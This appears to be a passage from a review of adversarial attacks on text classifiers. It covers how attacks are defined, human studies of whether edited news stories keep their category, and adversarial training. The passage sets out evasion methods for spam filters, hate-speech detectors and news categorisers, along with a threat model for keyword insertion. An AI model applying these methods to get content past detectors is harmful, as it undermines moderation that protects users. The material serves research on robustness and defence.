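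Jin and colleagues also say that people should give the altered text the same label, find the same meaning in it and consider it fluent. The formula includes none of these requirements. On AG News, TextFooler lowered a fine-tuned BERT's accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5%, but it changed 22% of the words, and the average similarity was only 0.57. The human evaluation covered film reviews and an inference task, so it doesn't show how many news stories kept their topic.

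Final scores may be low partly because small changes add up. The paper's pseudocode compares each candidate with the text as altered so far, although the main text describes a comparison with the original.

Even a high score is weak evidence about the category. TextFooler computes similarity with a sentence encoder, a neural network that turns a whole text into a vector, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

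$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Suppose an encoder produced only three numbers. The first represents general content, the second is positive for Business and negative for Sports, and the third represents the amount of detail. If the original business story is $(4, 1, 0)$, an edit that turns it into a sports story, $(4, -1, 0)$, has a cosine similarity of $15/17$, or 0.88, with the original. A more detailed version of the same business story, $(4, 1, 3)$, has a similarity of $17/\sqrt{17 \times 26}$, or 0.81. Any similarity threshold that accepts the detailed business story also accepts the sports story.

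Real encoders produce hundreds of numbers, and usually no single one represents the topic. But cosine similarity still combines all kinds of differences, and the one that decides the category may be a small part of the total.

Each of the three headlines keeps the original's five words and adds one, so all three would probably pass a moderate threshold. A stricter threshold might exclude one of them, but there is no particular reason to expect it to be (c), the one whose topic is most in doubt.

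### Four constraints on the text

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, wanted a common definition so that researchers could compare attacks fairly. An attack has a goal $G$, such as any wrong label, and a list of constraints $C_1, \dots, C_n$. It succeeds if

$$G(f, x') \text{ is true and } C_i(x, x') \text{ is true for every } i.$$

"Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language" proposes four kinds of constraint and illustrates them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's day" to "winter's day" violates semantics, and "Shall I compares thee" violates grammaticality. Heavy misspelling violates overlap, which limits how many characters may change. "Am I gonna compare thee" violates non-suspicion, because a reader would suspect that someone had modified the line.

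The table applies the four constraints to the invented headlines. The overlap row gives the number of characters one would have to add or change.

| Constraint | (a) football | (b) online | (c) Players' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantics: the meaning stays the same | Probably met | Mostly met; adds a detail | Not met |
| Grammaticality: no new errors | Not met | Met | Met |
| Overlap: few characters change | 9 | 7 | 10 |
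| Non-suspicion: the text looks unaltered | Not met | Met | Met |

If all four constraints apply, only (b) is a valid example. Headline (a) is excluded even though it is the clearest oversensitivity error of the three, since a reader would most likely still put it in Business.

Morris and colleagues say the choice of constraints should depend on the use. They note that researchers often require an edit to preserve meaning so that the correct output stays the same, but that this doesn't always work. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning, but it could change the correct answer if the task is to tell modern English from early modern English. With news topics, the opposite mismatch is usually the problem, as when "Programmers'" changes the headline's meaning but probably not its category.

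Morris and colleagues then tested whether two existing synonym-swapping attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, met the constraints on film and business reviews. Judges rated from 1 to 5 whether they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the required 4 ("agree"). According to a grammar checker, 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's had more errors than the originals. When judges saw a mixture of real and altered film reviews, they identified which were which 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

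Earlier studies often asked people how similar two texts were, but Morris and colleagues object that people may call two sentences similar because they differ by only a few words, even if the meaning has changed. Headline (c) could easily be rated highly similar in such a survey.

A stricter version of TextFooler shows how much the attack's success depended on lenient filters. It required a similarity of at least 0.9 between a word and its replacement and at least 0.98 between the original and altered texts, and it rejected new grammatical errors. Average ratings for meaning rose to about 4, and judges could identify altered reviews only 58.8% of the time. Against fine-tuned BERT classifiers on five datasets, none of them news, the success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

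This drop is a poor guide to keyword insertion, because most of it came from comparing each new word with the word it replaced. When Morris and colleagues removed only that check, the attack success rate rose back to 53% to 87%. Removing only the check on whole texts brought it to 23% to 45%, and removing only the grammar check hardly changed it. An inserted word doesn't replace anything, so the word comparison, which had the largest effect, can't be applied to insertion attacks.

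### The same label, with or without natural wording

A simpler definition for a topic classifier requires only that the correct category stay the same. *From Hero to Zéroe* (2020), a collection of tests with misspelled and disguised words, defines adversarial examples as "label-preserving modifications" of a model's inputs, with no further condition. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) also requires the correct output to stay the same, but found that few of the attacks it covered took this into account.

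The definition suits research into what a classifier has learned. A clumsy edit that does not change the topic still reveals an error, so headlines (a) and (b) are both valid. Whether (c) is valid remains unsettled.

*LBA* (2026), which presents a new attack, uses GPT-4o for part of the judging this definition requires, by having it reclassify altered AG News items. But GPT-4o matched the gold label on only 89.4% of the original items. If its label for an altered item differs from the gold label, its label for the original may have differed too, so a fair check would compare the two GPT-4o labels.

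Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, require an altered text to be both valid and natural. It is valid if people see the same relevant properties in it as in the original, which for classification means the same label, and natural if people believe that a human wrote it. Their definition is for systems whose texts eventually reach human readers. A fake news story, for example, has to convince people as well as get past the detector, and one that refers to "Donald Hobo" probably won't convince them. In their survey, which used reviews, existing attacks often failed both requirements.

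Under this stricter definition (b) is still valid and (c) is still unsettled, while (a) probably fails because of the stray word.

Naturalness is a matter of degree, though. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) re-examines the votes that Morris and colleagues collected from ten judges per sentence. For one film review, one judge thought the original was computer-altered, and seven thought the altered version was. For another, each version got five such votes. Any cut-off strict enough to exclude that second altered version would also exclude the human-written original.

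The cut-off would also have to be different for news items. Headlines leave out words that ordinary sentences need, and real AG News items contain leftovers from web pages, such as "quickinfo" and "hellip". Regular readers of such items might find a stray "football" less suspicious than readers of film reviews would.

### What the attacker needs to keep

An attacker with a practical goal may not care about similarity or grammar. Liang and colleagues call an altered text utility-preserving if it keeps its meaning and people can still easily classify it correctly. Their example is a spam message, which has to get past the filter and still deliver its advertisement.

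Spammers were inserting keywords long before BERT existed. In a good word attack, a spammer adds words typical of legitimate email and leaves the advertisement in place. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter (here the same as logistic regression) on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both methods add up word weights, so Lowd and Meek could calculate how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

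| How the spammer finds the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing word frequencies in ordinary text and in spam | 112 words | 149 words |
| Sending about 3,000 to 4,000 test messages | 59 words | 20 words |
| Sending about 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 words | 9 words |

The first row shows the result for the most useful source of ordinary text. For naive Bayes, this was a collection of Reuters news articles. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because many spammers already used them.

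The search with test messages starts from one blocked message and one accepted message. The program changes the accepted message one word at a time to make it more like the blocked one, until the filter only just blocks it. The program then adds each dictionary word separately to this borderline message. Any word that gets the message through is a good word.

A spam message is still spam however many good words it contains, because the category depends on the advertisement. A news category depends on what the whole text is about, so adding enough sports words can make Sports the correct answer. Keyword insertion in news therefore doesn't guarantee that the correct category stays the same, as the spam attack does.

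Usefulness can also be partial. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek describe the attacker's loss as a cost. If $x^a$ is the message that the attacker would ideally send, the cost of sending $x$ instead is

$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x_i - x_i^a|,$$

where $a_i$ is the cost of changing feature $i$ by one unit. For a spammer, adding the word "meeting" costs little, while deleting the name of the product costs a great deal.

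Gilmer and colleagues extend this reasoning to machine learning in general. They define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it started as a change to something else. What the attacker has to preserve depends on the situation, and they distinguish five cases:

- **Indistinguishable change:** the attacker receives an input and may change it only in ways that nobody can detect.
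- **Content-preserving change:** the attacker may change the input in any way that keeps its content.
- **Non-suspicious input:** the attacker may submit anything that looks real.
- **Content-constrained input:** the attacker may submit anything that carries a particular message or function.
- **Unconstrained input:** the attacker may submit anything at all.

Someone who illegally streams a boxing match only needs to preserve its content, since viewers will put up with a cropped picture. Email spam is content-constrained. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where an attacker would need indistinguishable changes and found no convincing case. They also recommend checking whether the attacker has an easier method. For example, many papers discuss subtle changes to stop signs that could fool a self-driving car, but knocking the sign over is much simpler.

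Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, make the corresponding argument about text. Someone who posts hate speech wants to get past the filter and still be offensive, so they don't need to hide the changes. Such an attacker's first priorities are to fool the detector, preserve the harmful meaning and use few queries. Small edits and good writing are secondary. The researchers limit this argument to security research. For other purposes, such as producing extra training data, the quality of the text may matter more.

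Their own attack, ROCKET, uses a form of keyword insertion. It adds words that are common in the category the attacker wants, such as "peace" in a hateful message, and then misspells other words until the classifier no longer flags the message. Against a fine-tuned BERT, it succeeded on 72.4% of the texts in a hate speech dataset but only 1.1% and 6.5% in two spam datasets. These rates don't show how much the added words contributed, because ROCKET combines them with misspellings. Human raters gave its toxic texts 1.98 out of 2 for preserving the harmful meaning, compared with 0.35 for BERT-Attack, which replaces words with ones a language model suggests.

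Chen and colleagues accept that spam and fake news work better when they read well. Tonni and colleagues give more examples, including fake reviews and phishing emails, where the attacker has to fool a classifier and then a person. A news story also has human readers, so an attacker who wants to change its predicted category may need fairly natural wording.

### Who would insert a keyword in a news story?

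A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and is allowed to change. Neither Gilmer and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues describe an attack on news categories, so a threat model for such an attack has to start from plausible motives.

The most obvious attacker is a publisher or public relations office that wants a story to appear in another feed. A company might want technology readers to see its new contract terms, or a betting firm might want a press release to appear among sports stories. The attacker needs to keep the intended message and any names and links, and the story should look plausible enough in its new feed for people to open it. The attacker doesn't care whether Business is still the correct category, and may even prefer a version that readers would put in the new category themselves.

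A company might also want to keep bad news out of the Business feed. This is harder, because the company usually doesn't write the reports about itself, but it could add words to its own press release and hope that news sites copy them.

Such attackers control the whole text but know little about the classifier. They can see which feed a story appears in, but usually not the probabilities that CLARE uses or the gradients that Xu's group used to find strong words. Each query could require publishing another story, so making thousands of them is unrealistic. A patient attacker could instead train a substitute classifier on stories the site has already sorted and look for strong words there.

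Publishers can also use easier methods, such as writing several accurate headlines and keeping the one that ends up in the feed they want. If the site accepts categories from publishers, as the engine behind AG News did for part of its stories, a publisher can supply the wrong category. If the site uses a language model, the attacker might try prompt injection, though that is a different attack from adding a topic word.

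Suppose the press officer of a machinists' union inserts the words. Headline (a) still reports the dispute, and if "football" is at the end of a long description, few readers will notice it. Headline (b) also works, unless calling the offer "online" confuses readers. Headline (c) puts a different group of workers in the dispute, so it loses the press officer's intended message. If the union represented athletes, "Players'" would make the headline more precise.

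### Verdicts on the three headlines

The verdicts in the table are judgments about invented texts and assume that the prediction changed in each case. The last row also assumes that the union represents machinists.

| Definition | (a) football | (b) online | (c) Players' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperceptible change, taken literally | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |
| Similarity above a moderate threshold | Probably valid | Probably valid | Probably valid |
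| All four constraints of Morris and colleagues | Invalid: ungrammatical and suspicious | Valid, if the added detail is acceptable | Invalid: different meaning |
| Same label | Valid | Valid | Unsettled |
| Same label and natural wording | Probably invalid | Valid | Unsettled |
| Still useful to the attacker | Valid, if readers overlook the word | Valid | Invalid: reports the wrong dispute |

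## What readers say the category is after the change

Only readers can settle whether an edited text still belongs in its old category, and several research groups have asked them. Most of these surveys used texts from attacks, which are meant to preserve the category. One used stories that language models had rewritten to fit a new category. None isolates the effect of inserting a single topic word into a news story, so they give only indirect evidence about keyword insertion. The attacked classifiers were all fine-tuned models or older networks.

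### Correcting the success rates on AG News

Xu and colleagues took 100 AG News items that TextFooler, CLARE and their own SP-Attack had all flipped. Two crowd workers saw each altered item with a category and answered "Agree", "Not Sure" or "Disagree" to whether the item belonged there. The share of "Agree" answers was 80% for TextFooler, 82% for CLARE and 87% for SP-Attack.

These shares allow a rough correction of the attack success rates. The last column of the table is the product of the other two and estimates how often each attack caused an oversensitivity error.

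| Attack | Attack success rate | Label preserved | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 65.2% | 80% | 52% |
| CLARE | 84.4% | 82% | 69% |
| SP-Attack | 82.7% | 87% | 72% |

CLARE has the highest raw rate, but SP-Attack is ahead after the correction. This change in order is not reliable, because the two corrected rates differ by less than 3 points. Each share comes from about 200 ratings, so the standard error of that difference is about 3 points. It is safer to conclude that, even after the correction, two of the attacks caused clear errors on roughly 70% of the stories that BERT had classified correctly.

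The calculation assumes that the rated items are representative of all successful attacks, but they may not be, because Xu's group drew them only from stories that all three attacks had flipped. TextFooler flipped 65.2% of the stories, so at least a fifth of the successes of CLARE and SP-Attack were on stories that could not have been in the sample. Stories that TextFooler failed to flip may need edits that do more damage to the topic, or they may have clearer topics, and we can't tell which from the ratings.

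A "Not Sure" rating also counts against the attack here, so the 13% to 20% of ratings that did not confirm the label include texts readers were unsure about as well as texts that had moved to a new category.

In an appendix, Xu and colleagues rely on their own judgment instead. Seven of the ten words with the highest flip capability on AG News were technology words, including "Linux". They argue that a sports or business story cannot fit better under technology just because one word has been changed to "Linux". This is plausible for a story of forty words, but their claim remains an assumption because they did not break down the workers' ratings by word.

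### Readers and unedited stories

Li and colleagues reported a less favorable result in the 2020 paper that introduced CLARE. They gave crowd workers 300 AG News items on which both CLARE and TextFooler had changed the classifier's prediction, and collected five answers per item. Workers saw the text without its gold label and chose the best of four categories. Their answers matched the gold label for 68.0% of CLARE's texts and 70.1% of TextFooler's, each with a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

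Readers' choices matched the gold label for only 71% of the original, unedited items, so the mismatches on almost a third of the edited items do not show that the attacks changed that many categories. Li and colleagues attribute the low match on the original items to overlap between categories such as Science & Technology and Business. In one of their examples, a story about Sprint's talks with Qualcomm over a network that would deliver live television to mobile phones has the gold label Sci/Tech. CLARE replaced "the chipmaker" with "Qualcomm" and "live" with "cable", and the prediction changed to Business. A reader could have chosen either category before or after the edit. The form also renamed one category "World & Politics", which may have drawn in stories with other labels in the dataset.

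CLARE's raw success rate in this experiment was 79.1%, and the corrected rate depends heavily on whether we account for readers' 71% agreement with the gold label on the original items. Multiplying the raw rate by 68%, the agreement after the attack, gives 54%, but this assumes the attack caused every answer that differs from the gold label. Multiplying by 68/71 instead allows for the disagreement that already existed and gives 76%. If the survey had not included the original items, it would have supported only the lower figure.

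Even the second calculation is incomplete, because it uses only the net change. Let $a$ be the share of answers that matched the gold label before the edit and no longer matched afterwards, and $b$ the share that changed in the other direction. Then

$$71\% - a + b = 68\%,$$

so $a$ is 3 points larger than $b$. Since $b$ cannot exceed the 29% that failed to match at first, $a$ could be anything from 3% to 32%. A large $b$ is unlikely, because an attack tries to move texts away from the gold label. But only a comparison item by item would show how many stories changed category.

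The form of the question seems to affect readers' answers more than the attack does. Workers who saw a proposed category accepted it for 80% to 87% of altered texts, while workers who chose among four categories matched the gold label on 71% of unaltered ones. A person asked whether the Sprint story belongs in Sci/Tech can reasonably agree, but might choose Business from a list.

### Majority votes and hand-made edits

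*A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Meng and Wattenhofer, 2020) reports higher agreement on AG News. The attack replaces words with dictionary synonyms, choosing the ones that bring the text closest to the boundary where the classifier's answer changes. Five crowd workers labelled each of 100 original and 100 altered items. The majority label matched the gold label for 90% of the originals and 81% of the altered items.

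Part of the difference between this 90% and the 71% in the CLARE survey may come from the voting rule. Suppose each worker independently matches the gold label with a probability of 71%. The probability that at least three out of five do so is

$$10(0.71)^3(0.29)^2 + 5(0.71)^4(0.29) + (0.71)^5 \approx 0.85.$$

If workers disagreed with the gold label independently of one another, a majority vote would raise 71% to 85% without any worker improving. Real workers tend to disagree with it on the same items, which makes the gain smaller, so the samples or the workers probably differed too.

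The drop of 9 points is harder to interpret. Meng and Wattenhofer counted an item as wrong if no category had a majority, so the figure doesn't separate stories that became unclear from stories that changed category. The attack also replaced about 15% of the words in the average news item (six or seven words), compared with 3% in film reviews, where the workers' accuracy fell by 2 points. Some of the news items may have become hard to read, but others clearly kept their topic. In a report on the execution of a man who had killed eight schoolchildren in Osaka, the attack replaced "killer" with "slayer", and an LSTM's label for the story changed from World to Sports. With 100 items in each group, chance could also account for part of the 9 points.

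Careful insertion by hand had no visible effect on readers. Liang and colleagues gave 23 students 20 texts each, half of them altered, without saying which. The students correctly classified 94.2% of the originals and 94.8% of the altered texts, a difference of one or two answers in 230. They also marked 240 places where they suspected a change, but only 12 of these matched any of the 594 actual changes.

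This is the only survey in which insertion was the main edit, and it supports the view that words can be added without changing the correct category. But the researchers wrote the insertions themselves and tried to keep each text easy to classify, which an automatic attack does not do. The texts also appear to be encyclopedia entries, whose categories overlap less than news categories such as Business and Sci/Tech.

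### Larger surveys on other tasks

Of these surveys, the one by Dyrmishi and colleagues had the most participants. They had 378 people label the sentiment of film and service reviews as positive or negative. Each participant saw five original and five altered texts in mixed order, and never saw both versions of the same text in this part of the survey. The altered texts came from nine attacks. Participants gave the dataset's label to 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered texts.

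The paper says that participants would put 28.1% of the altered texts in a different class from the original. That figure includes ordinary disagreement with the dataset, which affected 11.2% of the originals. A simple model can separate the two. Let $f$ be the share of altered texts whose sentiment really changed, and assume that readers depart from the correct label 11.2% of the time for any text. With two labels, a departure on a changed text brings the reader back to the old label, so

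$$0.719 = (1-f)(0.888) + f(0.112).$$

This gives $f \approx 22\%$ if altered texts are as easy to judge as originals. Some altered texts are garbled, so the true share is probably lower.

Results varied widely between attacks. For BAE and CLARE, which use words suggested by a language model, participants chose the dataset's label only 55.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Under the same model as before, the estimated share of changed texts is 43%. For TextFooler, which uses near-synonyms, participants chose the dataset's label 85.9% of the time, not significantly less often than for the original texts. A likely reason for the difference is that a language model suggests words that fit the sentence, and "terrible" fits most sentences about a film as well as "wonderful" does.

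In the film-review ratings by Xu and colleagues, however, the order of the two attacks is reversed, with TextFooler preserving 69% of labels and CLARE 83%. Xu's group used only texts that all three of their attacks had flipped, and they showed workers a label to accept or reject. Either difference could affect the result, but neither obviously explains a reversal of this size. It would be unwise to assume that an attack's preservation rate in one experiment will hold in another, even for the same kind of text.

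How often readers keep the original label also depends on the task. For *TCAB*, a collection of 1.5 million successful attacks, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) had five workers rate each of 5,581 altered texts on a five-point scale. The median rating agreed with the original label for about 81% of texts from three datasets of abusive comments, but for only 48% to 52% of texts from three sentiment datasets. A median at the midpoint of the scale counted as disagreement, which lowers both figures.

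One of their examples shows how easily the sentiment of a film review can change. An attack changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic", and the classifier was right to label the new version positive. An abusive comment usually contains several signs of abuse, so it stays abusive when one word changes. A full news item is similar, while a short headline is closer to the film review.

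### Stories rewritten to change their category

Some researchers want the correct category to change. A counterfactual is a slightly edited text with a new correct label, and developers use such texts as extra training data. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, studied how to check whether the label has really changed. (They are a different group from the one that attacked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.)

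One of their stories reports that the pitcher Randy Johnson struck out 14 batters as the Arizona Diamondbacks ended a nine-game losing streak with a 2–0 win over the New York Mets. Meta's Llama-3-70B rewrote the story to shift it from Sports to Business. The new headline places the streak in the stock market, Johnson strikes out 14 "deals" in 8⅓ "quarters", and the National League becomes the "National Exchange". Johnson, both teams and the score remain. The rewrite both inserts and replaces words, and uses far more business vocabulary than a keyword attack would add, but it still reads like a garbled baseball report.

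In another, less clumsy example, the edit changed the target of an e-mail scam from a police fraud chief to Manchester United's ticketing director. The paper labels the edited story Sports. Many readers might keep it in Sci/Tech, because it is still about phishing and only the victim has changed. The edit resembles the one in headline (c), "Players' union rejects new contract offer", where the inserted word also changes who is involved.

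The Johnson rewrite came from FIZLE, a method in which a language model picks the important words in a text and then uses them to write the new version. A second method, FLARE, extracts the features behind the label, finds the words linked to them, and changes as few of those words as possible. Five language models applied both methods, and 90 native English speakers labelled the results for 45 AG News stories per model and method, along with film reviews and inference examples. People chose a category other than the gold label for 62% to 84% of the FIZLE rewrites of AG News stories, depending on the model, and for 71% to 87% of the FLARE rewrites.

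Readers often chose the old topic even after a story had been deliberately rewritten to change it. With FIZLE, between 7 and 17 of the 45 stories kept their old label across the five models. Inserting one word should change the label readers choose even less often. The differences between the models are mostly too small to interpret, because a percentage based on 45 stories has a margin of error of about 14 points.

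These percentages probably overstate the effect of the rewriting, since the participants did not label the original stories. If they would have rejected the gold label on 29% of the originals, as the workers in the CLARE survey did, the edits could account for the rejected labels in as few as 33% to 55% of the FIZLE stories.

Agreement between the people labelling the texts was also modest, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 across the three tasks. For four equally common categories, that would mean two people chose the same label for 66% of the texts. At least two people labelled each text, and the researchers chose the label themselves when none had a majority. If exactly two people labelled each text, the researchers settled every disagreement, which could have been about a third of the AG News labels, and they knew what each rewrite was meant to achieve.

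### Do readers follow the inserted words?

Wang and colleagues offer two conflicting explanations of how people treat inserted keywords. In the first, readers recognise Johnson as a sports figure and discount the business terms, while a language model gives weight to both. In the second, readers rely on surface keywords and are misled by "stock market", especially if they don't know baseball, while a language model uses its factual knowledge and is confused by the contradiction.

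The first explanation predicts that people will keep the old label more often than models do, and the second predicts that people will switch more often. The AG News totals fit the second better, because people usually saw a new category in more of the rewrites than the automatic judges did. The paper also cites the inference task as a sign that inserted keywords strongly influence readers, since people saw a new label in 100% of the rewrites there.

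That figure is weak evidence. People may have seen more new labels because the correct labels really had changed. In the paper's inference example, a choir is singing in a church, and the rewritten second sentence says the church is completely empty and silent. A reader who calls this a contradiction is correct and has not been misled by a keyword. The paper does not report what readers chose for the Johnson story.

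Another difficulty is that the instructions described the study as being about how people "simulate model behavior", and the texts as explanations. A participant who took this literally would choose the category a model would give rather than the one that fits best. If they thought of computer programs as keyword matchers, they might choose Business for the Johnson story even though they considered it a baseball report.

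A better test would vary what readers know. One could replace Johnson and the two teams with invented names in half the copies and see whether more readers then choose Business. If they do, readers are using the names to discount the inserted terms. The test would also help define the correct category, since that definition depends on competent readers. If only people who skim the story choose Business, they were misled by the inserted word, and their answers are not good evidence that the category changed.

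### Language models as judges

Researchers often use another model instead of people to check the labels. Wang and colleagues compared 15 automatic judges with people. The table shows the share of AG News rewrites that each judge labeled differently from the gold label. BERT was fine-tuned on AG News, while Phi-4, a Microsoft language model with 14 billion parameters, was given only instructions.

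| Model that rewrote the stories | FIZLE: people | FIZLE: BERT | FIZLE: Phi-4 | FLARE: people | FLARE: BERT | FLARE: Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80% | 31% | 67% | 78% | 24% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 84% | 27% | 71% | 73% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62% | 31% | 71% | 71% | 13% | 33% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76% | 39% | 60% | 87% | 16% | 40% |
| Llama-3-70B | 64% | 46% | 64% | 73% | 44% | 44% |

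BERT kept the gold label far more often than people did. For the FIZLE rewrites by Qwen2.5-14B, people rejected the gold label on 38 of the 45 stories and BERT on 12, so BERT kept it on at least 26 stories where people rejected it. People might have rejected the gold label on some of the original stories too, but if that accounts for 13 of them (29%), at least 13 still look like invariance errors. A substantial rewrite can therefore fail to change the answer of the kind of classifier that is swayed by one irrelevant word.

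Phi-4 found nearly as many changes as people did for FIZLE but only about half as many for FLARE, so its good results for FIZLE do not guarantee good results on another kind of edit. Equal totals can also hide disagreement, since two judges can each reject the gold label on 64% of the stories without choosing the same stories.

A judge's accuracy on the original dataset was a poor predictor of how closely it matched people's answers. The fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa scored about 95% on AG News, and the language models scored between 71% and 85%. Yet across the three tasks, the fine-tuned judges were furthest from people's answers more often than they were closest. The group that matched people best was language models that had not been fine-tuned on the dataset and came from a different family than the model that wrote the text. The fine-tuned judges had probably learned the dataset's own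 conventions.

Even the best judge differed from people by 22.78 percentage points on average. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025 and are well behind current ones, so the gap may now be smaller. But a stronger model cannot remove all of it, because some of the gap comes from readers who disagreed with one another and from labels the researchers chose.

An inserted word can also mislead the judge in the same way as the classifier. For the Johnson rewrite, one judge, a version of Llama-3-70B trained on output from the model DeepSeek-R1, identified Johnson as a baseball pitcher in its written reasoning and called the stock-market phrase confusing. It still chose Business, because "National Exchange" could be a stock exchange. If the same word misleads both the classifier and the judge, the judge will report that the correct category has changed, and the classifier's oversensitivity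 error will count as a correct answer. A judge that favors the old label too strongly will count justified changes as errors.

### Better questions for readers

A survey on keyword insertion should have readers label the original stories as well as the altered ones. Different people should label the two versions of a story, so that nobody repeats an earlier answer. Researchers should compare the labels story by story, because the category totals can stay almost the same even when many stories change category.

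Readers should not see the gold label or the original text. Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) followed this rule in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* when they checked 690 factual claims that a language model had rewritten in persuasive language. Annotators judged each rewrite against the evidence without seeing the original claim, which might have anchored their answer. The researchers then dropped 8 of the 23 persuasion techniques because at most 80% of the rewrites for each had kept the label. The cut-off is rough, with 30 claims per technique, but they did the check before scoring the attacks, so techniques that often changed the label could not inflate the results.

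Readers also need a way to answer "both" and "unclear". Among the techniques that Leite and colleagues kept, fewer than 1.5% of the claims switched between true and false. A claim can therefore stop fitting its original label without fitting the opposite one, and readers couldn't report this on a form with only two choices. *Truth or Twist?* included an optional question about whether several labels applied but reports no results for it.

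The extra answers would matter for real single-word insertions too. In an example from Li and colleagues, CLARE inserted "Mall" after the name of a New York clothing shop in an encyclopedia entry, and BERT's prediction changed from Company to Building. A mall is a building, but the rest of the entry still describes the flagship shop of a retail chain. "Both" is a sensible answer, and if readers had to choose one category, BERT's change would be recorded as either a clear error or justified.

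Suppose three of ten readers choose Business for headline (c), three choose Sports and four say both fit. If the form allowed only one category, those four would have to pick one, and the share of readers choosing the original label could be anywhere from 30% to 70% for the same ten opinions.

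## Training classifiers to ignore inserted words

Altered texts need correct labels in training as well as in surveys. A common defence against attacks is to edit the training stories and train the classifier on them with their original gold labels. Nobody shows the edited stories to readers, so if an edit changes a story's category, the classifier still trains on the old label.

Xu and colleagues built a defence of this kind, SP-Defense, against one-word replacements. They trained their fine-tuned BERT classifiers, including the one for AG News, for another 20,000 batches on a mixture of original and edited texts.

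### Three ways to edit a training story

Each edited text differs from the original by one word, which the program chooses in one of three ways:

1. It puts a random vocabulary word in a random position. Since almost any word can flip some texts, even this sometimes changes the prediction.
2. It uses gradients to estimate which replacement would lower the probability of the gold label the most, and makes that replacement.
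3. It puts a "special word", one much more frequent in another category, in a random position. This covers words that attackers might use but that are missing from the classifier's own vocabulary.

The gradient estimate works like the one used for the flip capability $\kappa$, but starts from the original word instead of a mask. One forward and one backward pass therefore cover all 43 positions of an average item, so the method needs little enough compute to be used in training.

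Half of each batch consists of texts with edits chosen by gradient. For the other half, the program picks at random among unedited texts, random replacements and special words. If the three are equally likely, about one text in six is unedited.

The table compares the result on AG News with those of ordinary training, training with random replacements only, and training with A2T, a fast gradient-based attack that Yoo and Qi designed in 2021 to produce training examples. The last four columns give attack success rates, so lower is better.

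| Training | Test accuracy | SP-Attack | CLARE, one word changed | CLARE, any number | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% | 82.7% | 32.6% | 84.4% | 65.2% |
| Random replacement | 92.0% | 66.2% | 28.7% | 83.2% | 61.7% |
| A2T | 93.4% | 62.7% | 23.7% | 79.8% | 58.7% |
| SP-Defense | 94.3% | 33.7% | 19.0% | 81.4% | 60.9% |

SP-Defense cut SP-Attack's success rate by 49 percentage points, and accuracy on unedited stories rose slightly. The same training lowered the attack's success rate from 89.9% to 43.1% for DistilBERT and from 78.7% to 14.9% for RoBERTa. Training BERT took 1.4 hours with SP-Defense, compared with 15 hours with A2T.

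The protection is narrow, though. When CLARE could change several words, it still succeeded on 81.4% of the stories, only 3 percentage points less than before. Xu and colleagues didn't report CLARE's insertions separately, so the defence's effect on keyword insertion is unknown.

Another of their experiments helps explain why accuracy didn't fall. For each of the ten words with the highest flip capability, they deleted the word from 1,000 training items that contained it. On AG News this hardly affected the classifier's accuracy. Most stories that contain "Linux" have other signs of their topic, so a classifier can learn to give the word less weight and still label them correctly.

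### When the old label is wrong

If a developer adapts this defence to insertion, the program might produce headline (c), "Players' union rejects new contract offer", and keep the label Business. If the news site's rules put athletes' pay disputes under Sports, the correct label is now Sports.

In the earlier invented example, "Players'" raised the Sports score from −2.0 to 1.3, while the Business score stayed at 1.2. With only these two categories, the classifier correctly but narrowly favors Sports, at 52%. Training on the label Business produces a loss of 0.74, and the program adjusts the parameters to raise the Business score and lower the Sports score. For Business to reach 95%, its score must lead by 2.9. If only the Sports score changes, it must fall to −1.7, which means "Players'" adds 0.3 instead of 3.3. The classifier then gives the wrong answer with 95% confidence because it has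 learned to ignore a word that matters.

Replacement can do even more damage to a short headline, because it also removes evidence for the old category. If the program replaces "Union" with the special word "Quarterback", the headline becomes "Quarterback rejects new contract offer", which is an ordinary sports headline but is still labeled Business in the training data.

Such cases should be much rarer in full news items, but their frequency is unknown because Xu and colleagues did not have people check the training edits. The gradient method may produce more of them than random replacement does, since it searches for the words that count most against the current label, which often include words that change the topic. The resulting errors would also follow a pattern. In the relabelling experiment by Huang's group, patterned errors lowered BERT's accuracy far more than random ones did.

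Neither measure in the table would reveal the problem. The accuracy test uses unedited stories, and the attack tests contain no edits meant to change the correct category. If an attack changes a story's category by accident, the scoring still counts the old category as correct.

Most of the 49-point improvement is probably still real. When Xu's group asked crowd workers about successful SP-Attack texts, 13% of the ratings did not confirm the old label. If those ratings are representative, at most 11 of the original 82.7 points were justified or doubtful changes of answer. Even if the defence eliminated all of these, at least 38 points of the improvement came from fewer oversensitivity errors. The calculation does not measure how often the defended classifier now keeps its answer when it should change it.

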